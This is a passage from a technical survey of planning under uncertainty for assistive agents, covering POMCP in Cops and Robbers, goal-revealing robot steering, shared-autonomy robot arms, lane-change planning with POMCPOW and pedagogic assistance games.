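When the simulations are finished, the assistant takes the action with the highest average and observes what the human does. It keeps the matching branch of the tree and discards the rest. The particles stored at that node form the new belief. If there are too few, the program makes more by drawing an old particle, simulating the action the assistant took, and keeping the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one.

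This filtering applies Bayes' rule by counting. In the soup-or-sandwich kitchen, 100 particles would start as 60 for soup and 40 for a sandwich. The simulated human would reach for a tomato in about 42 of the soup cases and 8 of the sandwich cases. If the real human reaches for a tomato, the filter keeps those 50 particles. Soup accounts for 42 of them, so the belief in soup is 84%, as in the exact calculation.

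### Why the assistant waits or asks

Macindoe describes a position where the assistant stands at a one-way door leading west, with the cyan robber on that side and the red robber to the east. The human steps south, which is consistent with chasing either robber. A sensible partner would wait a turn to see which way the human goes next before committing to a target.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose both robbers are equally likely to be the human's target, and catching the right one is worth 1, discounted by 0.99 per turn as in Macindoe's experiments. The chase takes 10 turns if the assistant chooses the right side and 40 if it chooses the wrong one. The human's next move will reveal the target. A question and its reply take two turns, and the reply is right 95% of the time.

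| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go through the door now | 0.787 |
| Pass, then follow the human's lead | 0.895 |
| Ask, then go where the reply points | 0.875 |

POMCP can find the second plan without a rule telling it to wait. Below the action "pass", the tree has one node for the human going west and another for east. Nearly all the simulations that reach the western node have cyan as the target, so going through the door scores well there. Going through the door scores badly at the eastern node, where the search comes to favour chasing red instead. The average score for passing rises towards the value of waiting to see which way the human goes and then acting on it.

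Questions work the same way, with the reply as the observation. In this example, if the human's moves would stay ambiguous for six turns, waiting would be worth only 0.851, so the assistant should ask.

Fern and colleagues had expected a little look-ahead to be enough to decide when to ask questions. Macindoe tried a planner that looked one step ahead in its beliefs and then relied on values computed as if nothing were hidden. On one map, the assistant walked up to a one-way door and asked whether the human was after the blue robber. No answer could make it certain enough to go through, so it kept asking until the game ended. The planner calculated the value of each question as if it would be the last. POMCP simulates play to the end of the game, so its value estimates reflect that endless questions bring no reward.

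### Results on the maps

In the 2012 experiments, the assistant ran 50,000 simulations per turn in less than 2 seconds. Its models of the human moved greedily towards their targets 70% of the time. Macindoe's thesis used the same number of simulations on five small maps, each arranged so that the human's first moves were consistent with chasing more than one robber. The simulated human chose a robber at random, took the shortest route, made a random move 10% of the time and never changed its target. Each version of the assistant played 100 games per map.

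| Planner | Human model | Can ask? | Result | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | Takes the shortest route | Yes | Best overall | 1.4 |
| POMCP | Takes the shortest route | No | Slightly worse on most maps | 1.9 |
| POMCP | Coordinates well with the assistant | No | Close to QMDP, but very poor on map 2 | 8.9 |
| QMDP, as in CAPIR | Coordinates well with the assistant | No | Better than the line above on map 2 | under 0.02 |

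The map layouts explain much of the difference. Map 1 has no doors, so the assistant can turn back after a mistake, and the choice of planner matters little. On map 3, the human's target stays unclear for at least six moves, but the robbers start close together and the assistant can herd them while it waits. Map 4 has two robbers in a western room and a third elsewhere, and QMDP waits to see which way the human turns.

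Map 5 is symmetrical, with a door on each side. QMDP waits there too, but the simulated human meanwhile walks up the central corridor, and the two then face a long chase. When POMCP can't ask questions, it often gambles on a door early to prevent this, and its results vary widely. When it can, it asks within its first four moves on maps 2 to 5 and then goes the right way.

Better search explains only part of this success. The best version could ask its partner questions, which QMDP could not, and its human model matched the simulated human's movements exactly. When Macindoe removed both advantages, POMCP did about as well as QMDP on most maps but took hundreds of times as long. In separate trials on map 5, a much simpler planner that asked whenever it was too unsure which action to take nearly always found the best route.

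In Collaborative Ghostbuster, the second game in the thesis, POMCP and QMDP needed similar numbers of moves on both maps. The dog can turn round if it chases the wrong ghost, so knowing the target early helps little. POMCP took 6 seconds per move on one map and 13 on the other. A third game, Hidden Gold, also hides part of the world. In it, two pirates look for treasure at several marked spots. POMCP clearly beat a hand-written search rule on one of the four maps, the one where the order of visits mattered most.

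POMCP did worse on long chases. On a map with 1,105 states, it used 10,000 simulations and caught the nearest robber in 22.4 moves on average, close to the minimum of 18, but took 104.6 to catch the farthest, where the minimum was 44. On a map with 3,395 states, it never caught the farthest robber, even with 100,000 simulations and 31 seconds per move. If few simulations reach a capture, the search has almost no rewards to compare.

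Saborío and Hertzberg (2024) describe the same difficulty for factory robots in *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning*. A robot may fetch the right part long before the worker finishes the object and the reward arrives. In the simulations, they add a bonus whenever a step satisfies one of the worker's goal conditions, so the search gets feedback earlier.

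### Wrong models and missing particles

The cooperative human model caused the failure on map 2. Under that model, a human chasing the red or yellow robber would stand still and let the assistant drive the robber closer. The simulated human walked instead, so the assistant inferred that the human was chasing the blue robber, went through the western door and got stuck. The assistant also expected its partner to drive the robber back to it, but the simulated human never did.

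*POMCoP* had a different mismatch between its human models and the simulated human. The models measured progress by Manhattan distance, the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls. The simulated human used A* search, which finds the shortest route around walls. If the robber is just north of a wall, that route may begin by going south. Suppose a step south reduces the Manhattan distance to another robber, and the model spreads its remaining 30% evenly over four other actions. The model then gives a step south a probability of 0.7 if the human is chasing the other robber and 0.075 if the human is chasing the right one. From even odds, one such step lowers the belief in the right robber to about 0.10, and three lower it to about 0.001.

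With 1,000 particles, perhaps one would still have the right robber, and the next update could easily remove it. This is particle depletion, which Silver and Veness call particle deprivation. Each new particle starts as a copy of an old one, so resampling cannot restore a goal that has disappeared from the set, however strongly later evidence supports it. In the worst case, no particle reproduces the real observation and the program has no belief left to plan with.

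Silver and Veness replenish the set by altering particles at random. In their Battleship experiment, they swapped or moved the hidden ships and kept any legal arrangement. Macindoe's human models had a 10% chance of changing target at every step, which also brings lost goals back. The particles ran out completely fewer than five times in all the trials, and the program then tried to recover by drawing another 1,000. A game with a handful of robbers and 50,000 simulations is an easy case because every target starts with thousands of particles.

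The chance of switching was a disadvantage on map 2, however. It made the western door look less dangerous, because the human might still decide to chase blue. The QMDP planner allowed for changes of target when it updated its belief but not when it chose actions, so it treated the door as a serious commitment and avoided the trap.

### Steering people towards revealing choices

An assistant that waits has to take whatever evidence the human's next move provides. It can also try to arrange matters so that the next move reveals more. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, define a critical decision point as a state where people with different goals would act differently. They give the robot a set of plausible policies for each goal and average them into a distribution π̄ over the human's next action.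 The score of state s after history H is

M(s, H) = Σ D( π̄ᵢ(h | s, H), π̄ⱼ(h | s, H) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of goals i and j, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. If everyone starts by fetching a knife, M is zero. If soup makers reach for the tomato 70% of the time and sandwich makers 20%, and everyone else reaches for the bread, the usual distance between the two distributions is 0.5.

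At each turn, the robot builds a tree of its own moves and the human's possible replies. It scores every path by λ₁ × task cost + λ₂ × informativeness cost, where the second cost is lower for paths that should reveal more. It takes the first step on the path with the lowest total, observes the human, updates its belief and plans again. POMCP averages over what humans with different goals might do, and information counts only through the reward it brings later. Ghose and colleagues' planner picks a single best path, so the designer has to choose in advance how much weight to give information.

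The team tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The human and the robot take turns, and the task objective favours steps that many recipes share. If the human could be making either salad or stew, the robot fetches the last of the common ingredients instead of putting anything in the pan or the bowl. The human then has to put the kale in one or the other, which shows the robot what they are making.

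Trying every action would take too long, so the robot considers the five most likely actions at each of four levels, which gives at most 625 paths. A neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences estimates the recipe. Ghose and colleagues set the weight on information to 10 and on the task to 1. Completing a recipe without mistakes took 18.7 steps on average.

| Method in the cooking task | Average extra steps |
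|---|---|
| Steering, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions for the largest gain in information | 7.02 |
| Steering, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which follows the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The steering robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe, earlier than the others. Ghose and colleagues also tested each term of its cost function separately. With only the preference for shared steps, the robot predicted recipes well but wasted moves. With only the informativeness term, it wasted fewer moves but predicted poorly. This is nearly the opposite of what the terms' names suggest, likely because a robot that completes the shared steps leaves the human with only the distinctive ones.

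The rules of the task also favored steering. Neither side could wait, so an uncertain robot had to act instead of passing and watching like the cop, and a wrong guess added an unnecessary step. The gap would probably have been smaller if the other robots could have waited. The simulated humans also made no mistakes and never changed their minds. In two trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the human. Steering took one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the other methods took seven to ten.

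Ghose and colleagues used the same idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot is the human's opponent. The robot seeker knows six to eight routes the hider might follow but sees the hider only some of the time. It works out the critical decision points on the map in advance. It then shows itself to scare the hider towards one of them, moves out of sight, and watches which way the hider goes.

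This was faster than random exploration or direct pursuit in all four simulated environments. With real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker needed 27 steps on average. Random exploration took 39 more steps and direct pursuit took 24 more. Direct pursuit kept triggering the hider's escape manoeuvre, which was the same on every route and so revealed little about the plan.

### When learning the goal costs too much

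Steering, waiting and asking all take time, so they are worthwhile only if a wrong guess would waste more. In the one-way door example, suppose choosing the wrong side added one turn instead of 30. Going at once would then be worth 0.900 and waiting 0.895. With even odds, spending a turn to learn the target makes sense only if a mistake would waste more than about two turns. POMCP makes this comparison whenever it has enough simulations and a good human model. A planner with a fixed reward for information may keep gathering it after it stops being useful.

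In the cooking task, the robot that maximised information fetched an onion while the human was making a smoothie. Such a specific step can greatly change the estimate of the recipe, but it helps only if the recipe needs an onion. A planner can also ask too soon. On map 2 of Cops and Robbers, the planner that asked whenever it was unsure often did so just before the human's moves would have revealed the target anyway, and its chases of the red robber took longer than those of a planner that never asked. Ghose and colleagues note that passive observation is enough where revealing states are common.

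Steering can also change the goal it was meant to reveal. A human whose partner is stuck behind the wrong door may give up on the robber they wanted and chase the one still within reach. This would count as a success if the score were only the number of moves until some robber is caught. Macindoe assumed that people would rather stay in command than follow the assistant's plan, and made the simulated humans stick to their targets even when catching them was no longer possible.

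## Robot arms and lane changes: averaging over goals compared with searching

On most of the Cops and Robbers maps, QMDP did about as well as tree search when neither planner could ask questions. QMDP averages the value of each action over the possible goals and ignores what the action would reveal, so it should do badly only where that information matters. Researchers have tested this kind of averaging on a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick and on a self-driving car that has to change lanes among unfamiliar drivers.

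### Help that arrives too late

A robot arm can help people with severe motor impairments eat or pick things up, but steering one is tedious. The hand of the Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, can move in three directions and turn in three ways. A joystick with two axes controls only two of these six motions at a time, and the person must press a button to switch to another pair. Under shared autonomy, the person keeps steering and the robot adds its own motion.

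To add useful motion, the robot needs some idea of which object the person wants. Most earlier systems used predict-then-act, in which the robot predicts a single goal and helps only once it is confident. On a crowded table, the person may have almost reached the object by then.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built a robot that starts helping before it knows the goal. They treated the task as an assistance POMDP in which the hidden goal θ is one of the objects on the table. They tested the robot on grasping. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added studies of eating and gift-wrapping in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*.

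### From joystick movements to a belief

The robot updates its belief with a human model called maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. Inverse optimal control means working out from people's behaviour which costs they are trying to keep low. The maximum-entropy version assumes that people usually choose cheap sequences of movements and that the probability of a sequence ξ falls exponentially with its cost:

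p(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−C(ξ; θ)).

It follows that the probability of a single joystick input h in state s is

π(h | s, θ) = exp(V(s; θ) − Q(s, h; θ)).

Q(s, h; θ) is the cost of giving input h now and then continuing to the goal. V(s; θ) is a "soft minimum" of these costs over all inputs, −log ∫ exp(−Q(s, h; θ)) dh, which makes the probabilities of the inputs add up to 1. This is close to the Boltzmann-rational model, with costs in place of values. The main difference is that here the person's later movements are noisy too. Computing the soft minimum takes too long for an arm that moves continuously, so the robot uses the ordinary minimum.

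The method can learn costs from demonstrations, but Javdani and colleagues wrote a simple cost function by hand. The cost of each moment is a constant, α, far from the object and shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance close to it. They based this on their observation that people move quickly at first and then slow down to line up the hand.

If the person pushes the joystick straight towards a cup, at right angles to the direction of a block, each update under this cost function multiplies the odds of the cup against the block by e^α. The robot updates its belief 50 times a second. If α were 0.05, one second of steady pushing would multiply the odds by about 12, raising a 50% belief in the cup to 92%.

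Many systems use a shortcut to infer the person's goal, comparing only where the robot's hand started and where it is now. This is risky when the robot is helping. If the robot guesses "cup" and moves the hand towards it, the new position counts as evidence for the cup, and the robot becomes more confident because of its own motion. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by using only the joystick inputs as evidence. If the person gives no input, the robot's belief about the goal stays the same.

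### Averaging the motions

Hindsight optimisation is another name for QMDP. Here the robot averages the cost of each motion over the objects:

Q(b, h, a) = Σ b(θ) Q(s, h, a; θ).

It then moves in the direction that lowers this average fastest. To keep the calculation simple, the robot assumes that the person will stop steering and let it finish alone. This gives a formula for the remaining cost and makes the choice of motion depend less on the human model, though the robot's belief about the goal still depends on that model.

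Far from the objects, the averaged motion combines straight pulls towards each object, weighted by the object's probability. Suppose two equally likely cups are 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 centimetres to the right. The sideways pulls cancel, and the robot moves straight ahead at 80% of the speed it would use for a known goal. When the hand is directly between the cups, the pulls cancel completely and the robot waits for the person to choose. If the probability of one cup then rises to 0.9, the robot moves towards it at 80% of full speed.

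An object usually has several suitable grasps. One ball in the 2015 paper had 16. The robot plans its motion using the grasp that is easiest to reach, but it considers all of them when it interprets the person's joystick input, because the person may be aiming for a different one.

Javdani and colleagues gave two reasons for not searching further ahead. The person steers all the time, so information about the goal arrives without any effort by the robot. They also expected people to be frustrated if the robot moved the hand just to see which way they would steer. None of their studies included a planner that searched, so the results show how averaging compares with predict-then-act and other simple methods, but not what search would have added.

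### Grasping objects and spearing food

In the grasping study, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with averaging and once each with predict-then-act. The predict-then-act robot's confidence was based on the distance from the hand to the nearest suitable grasp, and the robot gave no help beyond a set distance. People finished significantly faster and used the joystick less with averaging.

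The participants did not like averaging more. Their mean answer was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer averaging), though with so few people this was not statistically significant. They felt significantly more in control with predict-then-act. One said of averaging, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred averaging let the robot do most of the work and only corrected its course, while those who preferred predict-then-act often steered against the averaging robot.

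The feeding study gave a different result. Twenty-three people used the Mico arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, and the analysis includes 22 of the participants. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering alone, predict-then-act, averaging, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

| | Predict-then-act | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| When help began | After 29.4 seconds on average | At the start |
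| Share of the time with help | 31% | Throughout |
| Compared with steering alone | No significant gain in speed or success | Significantly faster and more successful |
| Preference between the two | Lower | Significantly higher |

With averaging, people took an average of 18.5 seconds to line up the fork, so they had usually finished before the predict-then-act robot would have begun to help. Eight of the 22 people never had to switch control modes with averaging. The autonomous robot was faster still, but people tended to like it less than steering without help. One complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

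The difference between the two studies probably comes from when the hard part of each task occurred. In the grasping task, the hard part was turning the hand to fit the object, which came last, when the predict-then-act robot was already helping. In the feeding task, the hard part came first, because the person had to point the fork downwards before moving it over the plate, which meant switching modes several times. One person said of predict-then-act that "most of the hard work was done by me".

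The fork has to point downwards for every bite, so even a robot that picked a bite at random would have started with the right turn. Most of the advantage of averaging in this study therefore came from not waiting for confidence. Keeping the whole belief matters more when the goals call for partly different motions, as the two cups do. The confidence measure also made predict-then-act look worse than it needed to, because it depended on distance and ignored the direction the person was steering.

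Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, give a more general version of this point. Their program, BRACE, uses the whole belief to decide how strongly to mix the robot's motion into the human's. Let γθ be the best strength of help for goal θ and γ* the best single strength for the whole belief. The expected loss from using γ* without knowing the goal is

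½ E[ |U″| (γθ − γ*)² ],

where U″ measures how sharply performance drops away from the best strength. If every goal calls for the same strength, the loss is zero, and acting on the likeliest goal does no harm either. If the goals call for different strengths, a robot that trusts its best guess can do worse than one that uses the whole belief. In tests with high uncertainty about the goal, BRACE finished 23% faster than methods that inferred the goal first and chose the amount of help afterwards.

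### What people want from the help

Averaging also has drawbacks. The Mico sometimes misjudged the position of a bite, and when the person tried to correct the fork, the averaging robot kept pulling it back. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such corrections and reduce its help.

In the gift-wrapping study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot called HERB stamped them, and they could not both work on the same box at once. The predict-then-act version of the robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then committed to stamping a different one. The averaging version kept adjusting its motion as the person moved.

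Of the 28 participants, 26 followed the instructions, and the researchers had usable distance measurements for 21 of them. The averaging robot never came within 8 centimetres of a participant's hand, while the predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44% of the time. But constant adjustment made the averaging robot slower. The whole task took an average of 65.9 seconds with it, compared with 60.6 with the predict-then-act robot and 58.6 with a robot that ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a random order. Participants gave lower ratings when they had experienced a near-collision, but otherwise the method made no significant difference.

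People can like predict-then-act when the help is gentle. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes goals that fit the scene, such as opening the oven, and the robot updates their probabilities from the person's joystick movements. The robot helps only when one goal's probability passes 0.8, and its motion then has a weight of just 10%, so the person can easily override it. Eleven of 12 participants preferred this system to steering without help and to two other recent systems. Success rates and completion times were about the same as for steering without help, but people spent less time working the joystick. Neither of the other systems averaged over goals, so the study does not show whether people would prefer predict-then-act to averaging if both were equally gentle.

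Part of the discomfort may come from not knowing which object the robot has inferred the person wants. When two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest paths to them look much alike. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) presents a robot that chooses motions that also show the person which object it has inferred. People understood the robot's inference better and steered with less effort than with standard shared autonomy.

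### Why other drivers' traits matter

A self-driving car on a busy road has a similar planning problem, although it isn't trying to help the other drivers. Its goal is known, but it can't observe how patient, polite or aggressive each driver is, and these traits determine what happens when it tries to merge. The hidden parameter changes how the other cars move, whereas in an assistance POMDP it changes the reward. The car still needs a human model and a belief about the drivers' traits, and it still has to choose between averaging and searching.

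*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) simulates a car that has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. Up to ten other drivers each have hidden traits, such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness, which a standard traffic model turns into acceleration and lane changes. The car is penalised whenever any driver has to brake harder than 4 m/s².

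Suppose the car merges 22 metres ahead of another car while both are travelling at 25 m/s. With the study's trait values and the traffic model's usual settings, a timid driver in the car behind would brake at about 4.5 m/s², a normal driver at about 3.6 and an aggressive driver at about 0.9. A planner that assumes normal drivers would treat the merge as acceptable, but the merge would force a timid driver to brake hard.

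Sunberg and colleagues measured the value of knowing drivers' traits by comparing an all-knowing planner, which had every driver's exact values, with one that assumed every driver was normal. When the traits were unrelated to one another and both planners caused an average of 0.5 hard brakes per trip, the all-knowing planner reached the left lane in half the time, 9 seconds sooner. When both took an average of 10 seconds, it caused half as many hard brakes.

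A planner based on POMCP, which had to infer the traits, closed about half of this gap. When all the traits depended on a single level of aggressiveness, the planner closed it completely. Drivers spend most of their time near their preferred speed, so the car can infer that trait by watching. If speed also indicates politeness and following distance, the car soon has nearly all the information it needs. Otherwise it has little evidence about how a driver will react until it gets in that driver's way.

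### A tree search that turned into averaging

The POMCP-based planner was probably not looking ahead in the way its designers intended. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) proves that a slightly modified version of POMCP converges to QMDP when observations are continuous.

In POMCP, two simulations reach the same node only if they produced exactly the same observations. This works for squares on a grid, but speeds and positions are real numbers, and simulations almost never produce the same value twice. With no limit on new branches, the tree would be only one level deep. The 2017 planner therefore allowed only about ten branches after 2,500 trials of an action and sent later simulations down existing branches.

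That made the tree deeper, but each branch still contained only the particle that created it. Below the first level, the search therefore treated every driver's exact traits as known. QMDP makes the same assumption, and running more simulations does not correct it.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's remedy, an algorithm called POMCPOW, adds more particles to each branch and weights them by how likely they were to produce the branch's observation. A simulated driver who brakes slightly might be timid or normal, and both possibilities stay in the branch with suitable weights. The search can then plan for a future in which the driver's type is still uncertain.

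### Safety and success on the freeway

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) used a search that did track uncertainty, which allowed a fair comparison with averaging. The car now had to reach the left lane within 1,000 metres. A trip counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. All the planners used similar tree searches and differed mainly in their assumptions about the drivers. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of several penalties for unsafe events.

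| Planner | Assumption about the other drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical driver | Everyone is normal | Often reached the lane but caused many unsafe events |
| Naive | Traits are random and change at every step | Safe, but never succeeded more than 80% of the time |
| Mean traits | Each driver matches the average of the current belief | Usually better than the first two, but still overconfident |
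| QMDP | All traits will be known after one step | Better than using mean traits |
| POMCPOW | Uncertainty lasts until evidence removes it | As good as QMDP or better |
| All-knowing | Every driver's exact traits are known | As good as any other planner or better |

POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe trips or raised the success rate by 50% compared with the planners that did not track uncertainty. The naive planner could still predict average behaviour from a driver who had already refused to give way three times.

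How much POMCPOW gained over QMDP depended on how the traits were related. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all the traits, POMCPOW, QMDP and even the mean-traits planner came close to the all-knowing planner. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, and QMDP clearly beat the mean-traits planner, but all three fell well short of the all-knowing planner.

With a poor model of the drivers, a higher penalty for unsafe events could even produce more unsafe trips. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say this was probably because the car became more cautious and spent longer on the road, which gave more time for events it could not predict. The number of hard brakes per kilometre did fall. The planners also did worse when real drivers varied more than assumed, but lost little when they varied less, so it is safer to start with a broad range of possible traits.

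These results come from an idealised simulation. The simulated drivers followed the same traffic model that the planners used, their traits never changed, and the simulation's rules made crashes impossible. Real drivers would be harder to predict, and the gains could be much larger or smaller.

### When search is worth the extra computation

The robot arm and freeway examples suggest that averaging is enough when people reveal the hidden goal or trait regardless of what the assistant does, especially if the same early action suits several possibilities. They also suggest that search is worth the extra computation when the assistant's own actions determine what it will learn.

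We can check the second half of this rule on the test problems in Sunberg and Kochenderfer's POMCPOW paper. These involve no human, but the planner must choose between acting at once and giving something up to get information. In Light Dark, the planner must stop at a target on a line, but it can measure its own position accurately only around a spot ten steps away. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but the signal alerts the target and makes it harder to hit. In Van der Pol Tag, each clear look at a moving target takes 5 points off the score. The table gives average scores, and the third column is for the planner whose search turns into averaging.

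| Problem | POMCPOW | POMCP with limited branching | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 56.1 | −7.3 | −6.4 |
| Sub Hunt | 69.2 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Van der Pol Tag | 29.3 | 16.4 | Not tested |
| Lane changes | 30.9 | 29.6 | Not tested |

In Light Dark, the averaging planners headed straight for the target without finding out where they were. POMCPOW went the other way to get a good measurement and then came back. On the freeway, where the car does not have to take extra actions to get information, the two approaches performed almost equally well. The best score there was 36.0, from DESPOT, another tree search, which also keeps too little uncertainty in its tree. Sunberg and Kochenderfer concluded that the depth and quality of the search mattered more for lane changes than a detailed belief.

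The freeway with independent traits fits the rule less well. POMCPOW beat QMDP there even though the car had no action that gave up reward to gather information. One explanation is that the car learns how a driver reacts only by starting to merge, so its actions affect what it learns. Another is that the uncertainty lasts longer. QMDP may enter a gap because it assumes the uncertainty about how to respond to the driver behind will soon be resolved, while a planner that accounts for lasting uncertainty would leave more room. The experiments do not separate these explanations, so the rule should also allow for uncertainty that lasts long enough to make an early commitment risky.

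Even with a robot arm, steering does not always reveal the goal. Suppose two cups stand on shelves, one directly above the other, and the joystick is in a mode that moves the hand only forwards and sideways. The person's movements then won't show which cup they want. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, developed a robot that can choose the control mode in which the person's next movement should reveal most about the goal. In this example, it would switch to the mode that moves the hand up and down. In a pilot study, eight people could request such a switch whenever they wanted. They differed widely in how they used this option, but most of their requests came early in the task.

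## Cooking together: the game in which the human teaches

The assistants described so far interpret people's actions as if nobody were meant to learn from them, but people behave differently when they know they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured squares to reach a goal. Each colour (orange, purple or cyan) could be safe or lose them two points. Some people only had to reach the goal, while the others also knew that a partner would watch their route and then cross a different grid. These teachers made detours over the safe colours and stepped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the people who were not teaching. Both groups earned about the same number of points.

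A pedagogic human chooses actions partly to teach the assistant. A pragmatic assistant interprets the human's actions assuming that the human is pedagogic, while a literal assistant assumes that the human is not trying to teach it anything.

### When a worse action is worth taking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show why a human might teach even a literal assistant. The human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, which represents the human's goal, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

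Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human acting alone would make two staples. The assistant would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each and the total is 51, about 4.1 more.

Making one of each is best when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. A human acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

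### Planning for both players at once

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except the goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal, such as "take a tomato if you want soup and bread if you want a sandwich". The human, who knows the goal, takes the matching action. The coordinator sees the action and updates its belief about the goal.

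This turns the game into a POMDP, so at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The reduction also makes the problem much easier than a general game in which each partner has private information, because here only the goal is private.

However, each action in this POMDP now contains a full rule for the human. If the human has |A_H| actions, the assistant has |A_R| and there are |Θ| goals, the number of joint actions is

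|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|.

If the human and the assistant each have 4 actions and there are 10 possible goals, there are 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304 ways to choose a human action for each goal and one action for the assistant. An assistance POMDP uses a fixed human model, so it would have only the assistant's 4 actions to choose from.

### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through all these rules while still modeling the human as a teacher. They changed the Bellman update, the step in which a planner calculates the value of a decision from the values of the situations that can follow it.

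The planner considers conditional plans for the assistant. A plan σ consists of an action a to take now and a further plan v(h) to follow after each possible human action h. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so it already knows α_v(h)(s′; θ), the value of each further plan in state s′ for goal θ. For a human with goal θ, action h is therefore worth

Q(s, h; θ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, h, a) · α_v(h)(s′; θ),

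where the sum runs over the next states s′.

Now suppose the human follows a rule δ that gives an action δ(θ) for each goal. The expected future value is Σ b(θ) · Q(s, δ(θ); θ, σ). The action that the rule gives for soup appears only in the term for soup. It cannot affect the other terms, because the plan already says how the assistant will respond to every human action. The planner can therefore choose the best action for each goal separately:

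max over δ of Σ b(θ) · Q(s, δ(θ); θ, σ) = Σ b(θ) · max over h of Q(s, h; θ, σ).

In the example with 4 human actions and 10 goals, the left side compares 1,048,576 rules, while the right side needs only 40 values. The new update is

α_σ(s; θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over h of Q(s, h; θ, σ).

This works because the human knows everything relevant. A human who could not tell two goals apart would have to take the same action for both, so the planner could no longer treat the goals separately. The human must also be able to predict how the assistant will respond.

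To allow for an imperfect human, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum over the human's actions with an average, weighted by any model of the human that depends on the actions' Q-values, such as the Boltzmann-rational model. These Q-values include the assistant's later responses, so even an imperfect human tends to teach.

### Three planners for the same game

In exact value iteration, the planner builds all the plans for each step, working backward from the last. It applies the new update to each plan and discards plans that are never the best. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal for a rational human and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

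Point-based value iteration reduces computation further by keeping only the best plan at each of a limited set of beliefs. The planner uses the human's Q-values to calculate how likely each human action is under each goal, then does the usual update at the selected beliefs. The method's error shrinks as the set covers the possible beliefs more densely.

In ordinary POMCP, the designer supplies the human model before the search starts, whereas Malik and colleagues' version computes the human's behaviour during the search. At each history, the program stores the average score of every human action separately for each goal. If a simulation has sampled soup as the goal, the program chooses the human's next move using the averages for soup, plus a bonus for actions with few trials. The human's choices improve along with the assistant's as more simulations are run.

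Large games are still hard because the planner, though it no longer searches through the human's rules, has to consider different ways for the assistant to respond to each possible human action. If each player has four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to choose a response for every action the human might take next, and if each has ten, there are ten billion. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, proves that even when each round consists of one move by each player, no efficient learning method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most researchers doubt.

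### Run times in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested the planners in a kitchen where, at each step, the human and the assistant can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. The reward is 1 for the right recipe and 0 otherwise. The table gives the time to solve the two-ingredient game exactly.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
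| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients increased the difficulty more than adding recipes did, as expected from the number of possible responses. With three ingredients, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

Given an hour, ordinary point-based value iteration earned no reward with five ingredients, while the modified version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven. With POMCP, four ingredients and four recipes, the modified version averaged 0.63 after 30,000 simulations and the standard version averaged 0.43. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the problem within 30,000 simulations. The largest kitchen had about 10¹⁰ states.

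### A wait that means "sandwich"

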